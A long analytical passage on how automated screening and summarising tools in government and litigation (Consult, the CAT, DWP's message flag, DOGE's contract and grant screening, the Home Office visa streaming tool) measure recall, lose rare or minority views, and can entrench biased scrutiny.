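The order treated a recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but not as a pass mark. The parties also had to consider the kind of documents the search had missed, because one email in which competitors agree on a price could affect the case more than twenty copies of a newsletter. The party that ran the search had to give its opponent a table of the expert's decisions and copies of any newly found relevant documents that were not privileged. If the samples contained a substantial number of new and important documents, the review had to continue.

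The party could choose its own lawyer as the expert, and the opponent didn't automatically receive the sampled documents that this lawyer marked as not relevant. So the test protects better against honest mistakes than against a lawyer who doesn't want to find relevant documents. The court also applied the test to manual review, with a sample of 2,500 rejected documents, because people who read every document also miss relevant ones.

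Other courts have used similar tests. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), repeated some of the order's wording. But Ahmadia and colleagues, several of whom work for Relativity, found that federal courts have not provided a general way to measure whether a search succeeded. In a 2024 case against Uber, for example, a court ordered disclosure of recall but declined to say how high recall should be.

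### Urgent messages to the benefits office

DWP's case managers still read the messages that its urgent-message tool doesn't flag, as PublicTechnology noted when DWP published its record of the tool in October 2025. The effect of the tool's misses therefore depends on how many urgent messages wait in the ordinary queue, and for how long.

Converting the published precision of 15.3% and recall of 79.7% into numbers of messages requires knowing how many messages are urgent. Urgent messages made up about 1% of the data that DWP used to develop the model, but that isn't the true rate, because the other 99% were only a sample of ordinary messages. As an illustration, if 1% of the roughly two million messages that the tool checks each month were urgent, that would be 20,000. The flag would catch about 16,000 of them and miss about 4,000, and it would also raise about 88,000 false alarms.

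Even that may be too optimistic because of the keyword gap in the training data. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 urgent messages contain the specialists' keywords and 5,000 don't. If the flag catches 79.7% of the first group but only 20% of the second, it misses about 7,000 messages, and its true recall is 65%. A test that relied on the specialists' labels would still give 79.7%. DWP doesn't say exactly how it measured the 2024 figure.

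Unexpected wording may be a problem here too, as it was in the 1985 lawsuit. DWP acknowledges that unusual spellings could make predictions inaccurate, and it removed emojis and very rare words and phrases from the training data. This is a normal way to simplify a model, but a claimant in distress may misspell "eviction" or describe what is happening in words that few others use.

The tool should be a clear improvement for claimants whose messages it catches, because the old manual flagging took more than a day. Even so, case managers check their dashboards only "periodically" and may not see the red mark at once. Messages without the keywords were probably not flagged under the old process either. But if DWP measured recall against the specialists' labels, the software misses about a fifth of the messages that a specialist would have flagged. The old process would have flagged those messages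 after more than a day. Now the claimants have to wait until a case manager reaches their message in the ordinary course of work.

DWP can find out what the tool misses more easily than a law firm can, because its staff eventually read everything. The developers can retrain the model on the flags that case managers add by hand, and counting these flags would give a minimum for the number of misses. The true number is probably much higher, since a case manager who has just telephoned a claimant about an eviction has little reason to go back and flag the message. DWP does not publish the number of flags added by hand or how long unflagged urgent messages wait.

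A blind random sample would give a more reliable answer, but it would have to be large. In the example with 4,000 misses, only about one unflagged message in 470 is urgent, so a sample of 2,000 would contain about four urgent messages. DWP could also use Blair and Maron's shortcut of sampling messages that seem likely to be urgent, such as those with misspelt words for debt, illness or homelessness. This would give only an upper limit on recall, but it would show whether 79.7% is too high.

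## What clustering does to rare and minority views

A point can go unnoticed in a public consultation even if software processes every response. Officials who receive thousands of free-text responses usually work from a list of themes with a count beside each, and read only some of the responses themselves. If the list leaves out a point or gives it a misleading name, they may never learn that anyone raised it.

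### How a list of themes sets an agenda

Suppose a ministry proposes to replace paper bus passes with a phone app. One respondent writes that her mother can't afford a smartphone and wouldn't know how to use one. If the list of themes includes digital skills but not cost, an official who reads the list will think about training courses and not about free handsets. Whoever chooses the themes therefore affects which remedies the ministry considers.

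Labels have a similar effect even when the groups stay the same. "Resistance to change" and "loss of a service that works" could describe the same 200 responses, but "resistance to change" makes it sound as if the respondents only need reassurance. A short list of themes merges separate objections, while a long one can split an objection into groups so small that none of them stands out.

Officials also tend to read the most common themes first. The Department for Transport warns against giving theme counts too much weight. People choose whether to respond, so the share of respondents who raise a theme isn't the share of the public who hold that view, and a common theme doesn't necessarily deserve more influence than a rare one. The department's guidance encourages staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt".

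### Thirty responses about a legal defect

Suppose 1,000 people respond to the bus pass proposal, and 30 of them point out that the law doesn't allow the ministry to take paper passes away from disabled people. The ministry's report covers only themes that at least 5% of respondents raise, which here means 50 people. What happens to the legal point depends on how the software groups it.

| Where the software puts the 30 responses | Size of the theme | In the report? |
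|---|---|---|
| In a theme of their own, "no legal power to withdraw passes" | 30 (3%) | No |
| In two themes, "equality law" and "limits of the ministry's powers" | 18 and 12 (1.8% and 1.2%) | No |
| With 40 complaints that the consultation was too short, as "concerns about process" | 70 (7%) | Yes |
| With 150 responses about using the app with a disability, as "disabled access" | 180 (18%) | Yes |

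Giving the 30 responses a theme of their own is the most accurate grouping, but it keeps the legal defect they raise out of the report. Broader themes include the responses but hide what they say. An official who reads "concerns about process, 7%" may simply decide to run the next consultation for longer.

Counting is a sensible way to find out how many respondents share a preference, but the number of people who make a legal argument doesn't affect whether it is right. Counting also puts small groups at a disadvantage. If 2% of respondents are blind, an objection that only blind passengers would think of can't reach 5%, even if all of them raise it.

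The usual accuracy score would hardly register the loss. Suppose the software misses the legal point in all 30 responses but makes no other mistakes, and each of the 30 also raises one other theme. For these responses, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the F1 score is 0.67. The average over all the responses is

(970 × 1 + 30 × 0.67) / 1,000 = 0.99

A tool could therefore score 99% and miss the one point that might get the policy struck down in court.

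Two British tools use a 5% threshold for limited purposes. The Department for Transport's CAT comes with a calculator for working out how many responses officials should read, and its worked example assumes that every main theme occurs in at least 5% of responses. The developers of Consult, DSIT's theme-finding tool, excluded themes below 5% from one of their tests. Both tools still count smaller themes, so whether these reach a minister depends on the officials who write the report.

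### Consult and the disability benefits consultation

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a large test of Consult by the government team that built it. In 2025, DWP consulted the public on changes to health and disability benefits and employment support. Consult proposed themes for each of 17 questions, and DWP's policy officials approved the themes before Consult mapped responses to them.

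A total of 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. They saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and could change the ticks before saving. Two people separately checked each response in one phase, but only one did in a later phase.

| Comparison | Responses | Identical themes | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with a reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

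The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process, because it agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other.

#### Two people edit the same draft

The comparison favours Consult because every reviewer started from its answers. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, then one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer's list has an F1 of 0.80 with Consult's but only 0.67 with the other reviewer's. Consult would appear more reliable than the reviewers even if it had wrongly left out both C and D.

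This is a general feature of the design, because each reviewer differs from the draft only where she edited it, but differs from the other reviewer wherever either made an edit the other didn't. The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. A fair human baseline would need two people to choose themes for the same responses without seeing Consult's.

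In the later phase, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so they often noticed that Consult had left something out. They took a median of 19 seconds per response, but many responses were short, and those reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words. That is enough time to read the response and check the ticked themes, but it may not be enough to consider every unticked theme as well, which is how a reviewer would catch an omission.

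#### What the tests say about rare views

To see whether Consult's errors would change a policymaker's overall impression, the team ranked the themes by frequency before and after the reviewers' corrections. Themes moved by half a place on average, and only four of the 140 tested moved by more than two places. The team left out themes below 5% because a handful of responses can move a rare theme many places. That's reasonable for a test of the overall picture, but the test can't show how Consult handles rare points.

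Reviewers could also tick "none of the above" when a response raised something that wasn't on the list. They did so for 4.5% of responses in the later phase, which the team takes as a sign that the list missed no common points. But in the bus pass example, all 30 responses about the legal defect could be among that 4.5%. In the DWP test, 4.5% is about 3,200 responses. One person could reread them in about 17 hours at the median pace of 19 seconds each, and any important point the themes missed would probably be among them.

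The team found almost no difference between disabled and non-disabled respondents, which is useful evidence against a bias in the mapping. Reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.41% of responses from disabled people and 4.39% of those from others, and the F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815. But disabled people seem to have written most of these responses, judging by the narrower margins of error for their scores, so the result doesn't show what happens to a group that makes up a small share of respondents.

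### CAT with and without its answers in view

The CAT's developers tested it blind, against people who hadn't seen its output, and in live pilots, where officials started from its output and changed what they disagreed with.

| | Blind evaluation | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the CAT found | 75% (11 questions) | 90% (32 questions) |
| Mapping F1 | 0.75 (11 questions) | 0.93 (7 questions) |
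| Mapping precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Mapping recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Scores were higher in the live pilots than in the blind evaluation, as expected if officials anchor on the CAT's answers. The change in precision especially suggests anchoring. In the blind evaluation, the tool assigned many themes that people working alone had not. In the live pilots, reviewers left nearly all of the tool's themes in place, and they may have accepted some they would never have chosen themselves.

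But the live pilots used different questions, and the task may have been easier. In the pilots, the software mapped responses to themes that it had mostly written itself and officials had approved, whereas people wrote the themes for the blind mapping test. The Department for Transport also upgraded its models for some of the pilots, and the officials who checked the results knew the policy area, whereas crowd workers had produced much of the blind data. In the blind evaluation of theme recall, a language model decided which of the tool's themes matched the human ones, and that model made mistakes.

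A closer comparison comes from two questions on which human researchers agreed with each other to a similar degree. The department measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On a question about a national transport strategy, the kappa between two researchers was 0.77, and the kappa between the CAT and the blind human analysis was 0.60. On a question to residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, the kappa between researchers was 0.75, but the kappa between the CAT and a reviewer who had edited its output was 0.92. Anchoring would again produce this pattern. However, each comparison rests on only 50 responses, and the Kharkiv question may have suited the software better.

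The department could settle the matter by giving the same responses and themes to two randomly chosen groups of analysts and showing only one group the tool's answers. Any systematic difference between the groups would be due to seeing the answers. That difference wouldn't show which group was right, since a suggestion can also remind an analyst of a theme she had overlooked.

#### The search for rare themes

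The CAT is the more promising of the two British tools for anyone with a rare objection, because it searches separately for rare themes, or "golden insights". After officials reviewed the lists in the live pilots, the lists contained 480 main themes and 749 rare ones.

The tool had found 90% of the rare themes on the officials' final lists. For a consultation on booking driving tests, it had found all of them, which means the officials added none. But they had little chance of discovering one that the tool had missed. That consultation had about 25,600 responses per question. Suppose ten people raised a point and officials read 120 responses at random, the number that the department's calculator gives in one example. The chance that they would read any of the ten is

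1 − (1 − 10 / 25,600)^120 ≈ 5%

The check is good at removing unimportant points from the tool's list but poor at finding missing ones. The blind evaluation doesn't show whether the tool misses rare themes, because its data did not separate them from main ones.

A successful search for rare themes also gives officials more to read. The driving test consultation produced an average of 64 rare themes per question, compared with 16 main ones. Someone has to decide how to order a list of 64, and an official in a hurry may stop before reaching one that points out a legal defect.

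### One set of comments, four models

The choice of language model also affects the themes. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models the same 1,260 public comments on an American rule about what shops must stock to accept food stamps. Each model had to label each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and name its main argument in one or two words.

The models recognised support and opposition about equally well, with average accuracies between 93% and 96%, but their themes differed much more. Gemini and GPT-5.4 produced an average of more than 230 different themes, Llama 162 and Mistral 137. After the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings, all four models agreed on both the stance and the theme of only 1.4% of comments. For 78% of comments, the models gave three or four different themes.

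A convenience store worker commented that the shop already stocked more fresh food, that food stamp users weren't its only customers, and that minimum quantities would make perishable food go to waste. One model labeled the comment "inventory waste", and the others used variations on the burden for small businesses. Both readings are fair, but an official who saw "inventory waste" might exempt perishable goods, while one who saw "small business impact" might exempt small shops.

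Asking each model to name one main argument exaggerates the disagreement, because a model has to pick one even when a comment makes three. Consult and the CAT, by contrast, can place a response under several themes. The 1.4% also depends on how similar two labels must be to count as the same, and Najera and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to set this threshold.

When the researchers supplied 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed, full agreement among the models rose to 30% of comments. On most of the rest, the models split between two categories. On 150 comments that the team had classified by hand, the models chose the right category between 41% and 70% of the time, though they correctly judged support and opposition more than 90% of the time. A ministry that tested only whether a tool could tell supporters from opponents would not detect these category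 errors.

A fixed list of categories can also make models agree by removing the alternatives. If none of the 17 categories covers legal defects, four models may all file a comment about one under "economic impact", and their agreement would reflect the list more than what the comment said.

In a smaller exercise, a human annotator labelled 40 of the comments. After seeing the models' labels, the annotator changed 21 of the 40. Twelve of the new labels matched a theme that a model had already suggested, but nine matched neither the models' first suggestions nor the annotator's own. So seeing a model's interpretation can prompt a new idea as well as move a person towards that interpretation. With only one annotator, the exercise can't show how common either effect is, but it suggests that showing officials several competing groupings side by side might be useful.

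### Minority opinions in summaries

Some offices may skip the theme list and ask a language model for a summary, but a page of prose has even less room for rare points than a table. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 models' summaries of American participants' opinions on subjects such as tariffs and tipping. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two of the questions and looked at how well the summaries covered minority views.

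They defined a minority in two ways. One was to ask participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. The other was to look for unusual opinions with embeddings. For each opinion, the software calculated a local outlier factor, which is roughly

outlier factor = average crowding around its neighbours / crowding around the opinion itself

An opinion with a factor well above 1 has fewer close neighbours than the opinions around it. For the tariff question, the researchers calculated the factor separately for supporters, opponents and neutral participants, and counted the top 10% in each group as outliers. One person held the ordinary position of welcoming tariffs, but for the unusual reason that they restart conversations about race.

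Each opinion then received a score from 0 to 1 for how well the summary represented it. Opinions from people who saw themselves as a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's on tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes people's lives. The outliers scored an average of 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the gap.

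These gaps are small but consistent across most models. Their practical meaning is hard to judge because a trained model assigned the scores, and its correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. The general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges matched human ratings much less well. The study also compares the models only with one another, not with human summarisers, who also have to leave things out of a short summary.

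The participants who felt alone in their opinion were mostly not the ones with unusual arguments, and the two groups overlapped by less than 10%. Many who felt alone had said something fairly common, such as that they weren't sure and needed more data. Those with an unusual argument often didn't realise it. A ministry that wants to protect minority views therefore can't rely on respondents to identify themselves, and software that flags unusual wording may miss people who feel unheard.

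#### Speeches in the middle of a debate

Where a contribution appears can also affect whether it reaches the summary. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) used five models to summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They then used another model to extract from each summary what a particular speaker had said. If the extract closely matched the original speech, the summary had represented that speaker well. This method catches mistakes that ordinary tests can miss, such as attributing an argument to the wrong person. Three experts checked a sample of the extracts and judged 96% to be accurate.

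Four of the five models clearly neglected speakers in the middle. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the smaller Gemma and Phi models favoured late ones and often ignored those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had a much weaker bias. The study's regression coefficients imply the following scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model and method | Opening speech | Middle speech | Closing speech |
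|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Working in stages reduced the bias, but telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't. The model first summarised every speech under headings such as issue, position and proposal, then combined the material under each heading, and then wrote the final summary. As the table shows, some of the gain for speakers in the middle came from those who spoke first.

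The summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of the loss may have occurred in translation. Speakers from left-of-centre parties were represented more faithfully than others, mainly because the summaries left out less of what they said.

The American study of opinions found that the order of the texts had no meaningful effect, perhaps because they were short and the summaries didn't have to name each contributor. Consultation responses are more like those opinions than like speeches. As an easy precaution, the CAT still shuffles the responses each time a model looks for themes, so that nobody's answer is always in the middle.

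### Mass campaigns

Campaign groups often give supporters a letter to sign and send. One organised group can fill the top of the theme list if an office counts every copy, but counting all the copies as one may leave thousands of people represented by a single entry.

Consult had trouble with campaign responses at first. People used a third-party campaign site to send DWP answers to three questions, including what losing a disability payment would mean for them. Two reviewers checked each response. Consult's F1 scores with them were about 0.46 and 0.42, and their score with each other was about 0.48. Because both reviewers edited Consult's draft, they would normally agree with each other less than with Consult. They agreed with each other slightly more, which suggests they made some of the same corrections.

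In the next phase, with one reviewer and 500 responses per question, Consult's F1 rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the results encouraging but doesn't explain the rise. DWP may have improved the themes in between, as it did for the main consultation. The later reviewers may also have corrected less. Without a blind comparison, the higher score doesn't show which happened.

#### Forty-two million comments

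American agencies deal with far larger campaigns. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) contains 42.3 million comments that the public sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of them, including about 25 million on its 2017 decision on internet regulation.

The researchers first grouped near-identical letters with a method called MinHash, and then used a language model to extract specific claims from representative letters in each group. MinHash estimates how many short word sequences two texts have in common:

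similarity = sequences in both texts / sequences in either text

Suppose a campaign's letter has 200 words, and one supporter adds 20 words about an accident at her workplace. The original has 196 five-word sequences, and her version has those plus 20 more. The two letters therefore share 196 of 216 sequences, a similarity of 0.91, so software would probably treat hers as a copy. If the office then reads only one letter from the group and it isn't hers, it will miss her claim about the accident. The office could avoid this by removing the shared text and reading what is left.

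Spangher and colleagues linked about 18% of comments to a response from the agency. When each group of comments is counted once, the share was between 27% and 87%, depending on the agency. The difference makes sense if agencies often answer individual comments but not the largest campaigns. If an agency receives 50,000 copies of one letter and 50 separate comments, and answers 30 of the separate ones, it has answered 59% of the groups but only 0.06% of the comments. Language models made these links, and individual links could be wrong, though the method recovered 88% of the links that an earlier researcher had found in the internet proceeding.

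A rare comment can get an agency's attention, partly because agencies must answer significant objections however few people raise them. About 30% of the commenters brought specialised knowledge, and agencies sometimes adopted their wording in the final rule. An agency that read only the most common themes would miss much of that material.

#### Comments written by AI

A campaign can now use a chatbot to write a different version of its letter for each supporter, and software that searches for shared word sequences won't detect these versions as copies. Grouping by meaning would put them together, but it would also group letters from people who had reached the same view on their own.

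Campaign letters can push other people's points down a list without mentioning them. Suppose 60 of 1,000 responses say that a new bus station has no step-free entrance. At 6%, the point is above a 5% threshold for inclusion in the report. If a campaign then sends 500 letters about bus fares, the same 60 responses make up only 4% and drop out of the report, even though nobody has answered the objection or changed their mind about it.

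AI-written comments may also make the responses more alike. DOCKET asked language models how proposed rules should change and found that only 18% to 30% of their feedback matched points human commenters had made. The models tended to make broad criticisms, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models sided with government and industry more often than with labour unions, and asking them to adopt a particular role didn't solve this. They agreed with up to 68% of government claims, but in one case with only 26% of union claims.

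Comments that people write with a chatbot may not have the same faults. A union member who describes her own job to a chatbot supplies the kind of detail the models lacked in the test. The risk is greater when someone only asks for an objection to a rule.

### How people do the same work

Defenders of these tools can reply that human analysis loses rare and minority views too. On ten questions for which the Department for Transport had comparable figures, average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52 between people and 0.56 between the CAT and people. Trained crowd workers did most of this human coding. On the transport strategy question, two of the department's own researchers worked carefully from a shared list of themes, and they agreed with each other more than the CAT agreed with the human analysis. So the tool may do as well as a hurried or inexperienced team but not as well as a good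 one.

Rare themes are also hard for people to judge. People agreed on 92% of all decisions about whether a theme was present, but most of these were easy decisions that it was absent. If two people each tick a theme at random for 5% of responses, they will agree 90.5% of the time. When the department gave presence and absence equal weight, agreement among people fell to 70%.

Human analysts often don't read everything either. They typically draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the department recommends 100 to 200 responses. For very large consultations, they may analyse only a sample from start to finish. In a sample of 150, the chance of meeting a point that one respondent in 500 makes is

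1 − (499 / 500)^150 ≈ 26%

The other 74% of the time, the point does not enter the list. Consult and the CAT process every response, which gives rare points a chance they might not otherwise have.

The legal defect in the bus pass example comes up more often than that. An analyst who reads 100 of the 1,000 responses can expect about three of them to mention it. If she knows transport law, she can call the ministry's lawyers after reading the first one, without waiting to see whether the point reaches 5%. If she doesn't know transport law, she may well file it under "concerns about process" herself.

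## Who sets the criteria and whose cases rise to the top

Many documents rank high or low because someone chose what the software should look for. In IPIC, the Home Office's immigration case tool, managers pick the filters and the order of priority. Defenders point out that governments are entitled to set priorities and have to apply them somehow. Critics reply that the people who write the criteria may lack the authority or knowledge to do so, and that a tool can keep picking out the same groups whether or not their cases justify it.

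### Contracts marked "munchable"

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, wrote a script to sort them. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's new cost-cutting unit. The investigative newsroom ProPublica (2025), which obtained the code, reports that he finished the first version on his second day on the job.

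The script used a language model first to extract details such as the contract's number and total value, then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. The prompt instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag "soft services", work that VA staff could do themselves, and anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In both steps the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, and the opening pages of a contract contain little more than a summary.

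The prompt didn't define DEI or "core medical/benefits", or explain which services the law requires VA to have. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that the model had flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from clinical care. In another case, the model flagged a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. It had marked every detail it was supposed to find as "not found", but flagged the contract anyway on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support.

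The model treated missing information as a reason to cancel, so a contract with an uninformative opening could go to the top of the list. Lavingia could have told it to read further or to send such contracts to a person, but according to ProPublica, the prompt's only clarifications about past errors dealt with contracts that the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought that one passage probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that the script wasn't "aggressive enough". If developers correct only the missed contracts, the list will grow, and the number of wrong flags probably will too.

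#### What officials said about human review

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top and the others below. He said nobody terminated a contract without human review, and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and just follow its output. VA's press secretary said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any. Lavingia said staff also corrected the values the model had extracted. The model had listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

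Many people inside VA told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff had little room to defend contracts on DOGE's earlier lists. One employee recalled getting only a few hours to respond, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters.

The script flagged 2,000 of VA's 76,000 contracts, and VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts by June 2025. Even if all of those were flagged, most flagged contracts had not been cancelled, so officials hadn't simply followed the script. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that were both flagged and cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This overlap is weak evidence that the flags influenced anyone, because if VA had picked 600 contracts to cancel at random, about 16 of them would have been flagged.

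The real overlap is at least two dozen and may be much larger, because VA hasn't disclosed a reliable list of cancellations. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancellations, dozens more than appeared on the department's own lists. A complete list would allow a better test, comparing how often VA cancelled flagged contracts with how often it cancelled unflagged ones for similar services.

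### Humanities grants and a question to ChatGPT

A lawsuit has revealed much more about DOGE's work at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. In April 2025 DOGE terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, uses emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct how the grants were selected.

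NEH staff first rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, based on how closely it related to DEI, "environmental justice" or "gender ideology". Justin Fox of DOGE separately searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "equality", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as not applicable.

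Fox gave ChatGPT each short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, with an explanation of fewer than 120 characters. He did this for 1,162 grants, according to a list of court exhibits published by ACLS (2026), one of the scholarly associations that sued. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

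The words "at all" set a very low threshold, since most work in the humanities has some connection with a culture or a group of people. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition and for the preservation of old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

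Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, didn't know Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but said the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but the government couldn't name one grant he had kept because he disagreed with an answer.

#### Selecting grants or supplying reasons

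McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE linked to DEI and terminated for that reason alone. But DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. So roughly 400 grants outside the 1,057 also lost their funding, and a "no" from ChatGPT can't have done much to protect a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that DOGE was looking for any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI.

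The order of a list hardly matters when an office cancels about 97% of it. ChatGPT's main contribution may have been a written reason for each cancellation, which made a mass termination look like a series of individual assessments. This is a different problem from a ranking that steers an honest reviewer, and a better ranking wouldn't solve it.

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and rejected the argument because DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that she also barred the administration from enforcing them.

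Greater accuracy would have helped at VA, where the stated aim was to protect patient care. A model with access to whole contracts and information about how hospitals work might have classified ceiling lifts as part of that care. At NEH, a more accurate model would have spared the whaling museum, but it would also have picked out the disfavoured ideas more reliably, and McMahon's objection to selecting grants by viewpoint would still apply.

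### Benefit claims chosen for review

Selection can also be uneven without anyone intending it. DWP is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims staff should check for fraud and incorrect payments in its Targeted Case Review programme. The department's top official, Sarah Healey, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected, according to the 2026 International Business Times UK news report *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

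The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. It also found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. If so, about four in five people reviewed had a correct claim, and the group worries about the stress the reviews cause them.

DWP replied that a member of staff will always make the decision on each case selected for review, and that it supports vulnerable customers throughout. It credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion. The fairness findings are about the choice of whom to check. As with the fraud scores for Universal Credit advances, DWP's reply does not cover that choice, only the decision on payment.

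The 21% figure describes the review programme, so it is a baseline for the new model to beat and doesn't show how well the model works. Interpreting the fairness findings also requires knowing how accurate disabled claimants' claims are. If these claimants face more complicated rules, they may make more honest mistakes, and a good tool would then select more of their claims. If their claims are no less accurate than other people's, DWP would be examining them more often for no benefit.

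DWP can't settle this by looking only at where it found errors in the past.

### How past findings confirm themselves

Suppose two groups of claimants, A and B, both have an error rate of 10%. Past reviews found 20 errors in group A and 10 in group B. The office now has time for 300 reviews and divides them in proportion to those counts, so group A gets 200 and group B gets 100. At a 10% error rate, staff find 20 errors in group A and 10 in group B. The new results match the old ones, and the office will probably conclude that it was right to concentrate on group A.

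The first imbalance may have been due to chance. If an office reviewed the two groups equally and found 30 errors, chance alone would produce a split of 20 to 10 or wider about one time in ten. The rule for allocating reviews then preserves that split.

In general, let s be group A's share of the reviews, and let a and b be the error rates in the two groups. On average, group A's share in the next round is

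s′ = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

If groups A and B have equal error rates, group A's share of the reviews stays the same. If the rates differ slightly, the imbalance grows with each round. For example, if 11% of group A's claims and 10% of group B's contain an error, and each group starts with half the reviews, group A would get about 72% of them after ten rounds.

In the example with equal rates, staff found 20 errors in 200 reviews of group A and 10 in 100 reviews of group B. An office that divides the errors by the number of reviews will see that the rate is 10% in both groups.

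#### When one group gets a harder look

That check fails if staff examine one group more thoroughly. Suppose again that 10% of claims in each group contain an error, but staff expect more errors in group A and check its claims carefully enough to catch 80% of the errors. They catch only 40% in group B. The office starts with the same number of reviews for each group, then divides later reviews according to how many errors the latest ones found in each.

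| Round | Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Errors found in A | Errors found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 240 | 60 | 19.2 | 2.4 |

By the third round, group A gets four times as many reviews as group B. Staff also look harder in each review of group A, so in every round they find errors in 8% of its reviewed claims and 4% of group B's. Dividing errors by reviews therefore still makes group A look twice as unreliable, even though the two groups' claims are equally reliable.

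A machine-learning model that learns only from past reviews has no examples of errors in claims that nobody reviewed, and it will learn to expect fewer errors wherever staff checked less thoroughly. It can therefore select some groups for review more often than others, although such models don't usually divide reviews between groups by a fixed rule. Developers can leave age or disability out of the data and still get this result if other details, such as payment type, are closely related to them.

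### The visa streaming tool

One of the best-known examples of uneven scrutiny is the "Streaming Tool", which the Home Office introduced in 2015 to sort visa applications. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) explains that the software rated each application red, amber or green using risk data that included the applicant's nationality. The colours meant high, medium and low risk, according to EIN, an immigration law news service. A human official then decided each application.

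Ministers helped set the criteria. British law lets a minister authorise officials to examine applications from certain nationalities more closely, even though this is direct discrimination, and such an authorisation was in force at the time.

Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) says that people with "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores, and that officials treated their applications with more scepticism and took longer to decide them. This is one side's account, since barristers from Monckton Chambers represented the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), which challenged the tool in court with the campaign group Foxglove. But the government's own immigration inspectorate raised a similar concern in 2017, warning that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool" and that the Home Office's checks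 took no account of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes.

JCWI also alleged a feedback loop, which Civil Service World described when the Home Office suspended the tool. If officials examine applicants from one country more sceptically, they will probably refuse more of them. Those refusals enter the visa statistics, which help keep the country on the list of suspect nationalities, so its next applicants get red ratings too. This resembles the example of staff looking harder at group A, in which counting refusals per application wouldn't reveal the problem.

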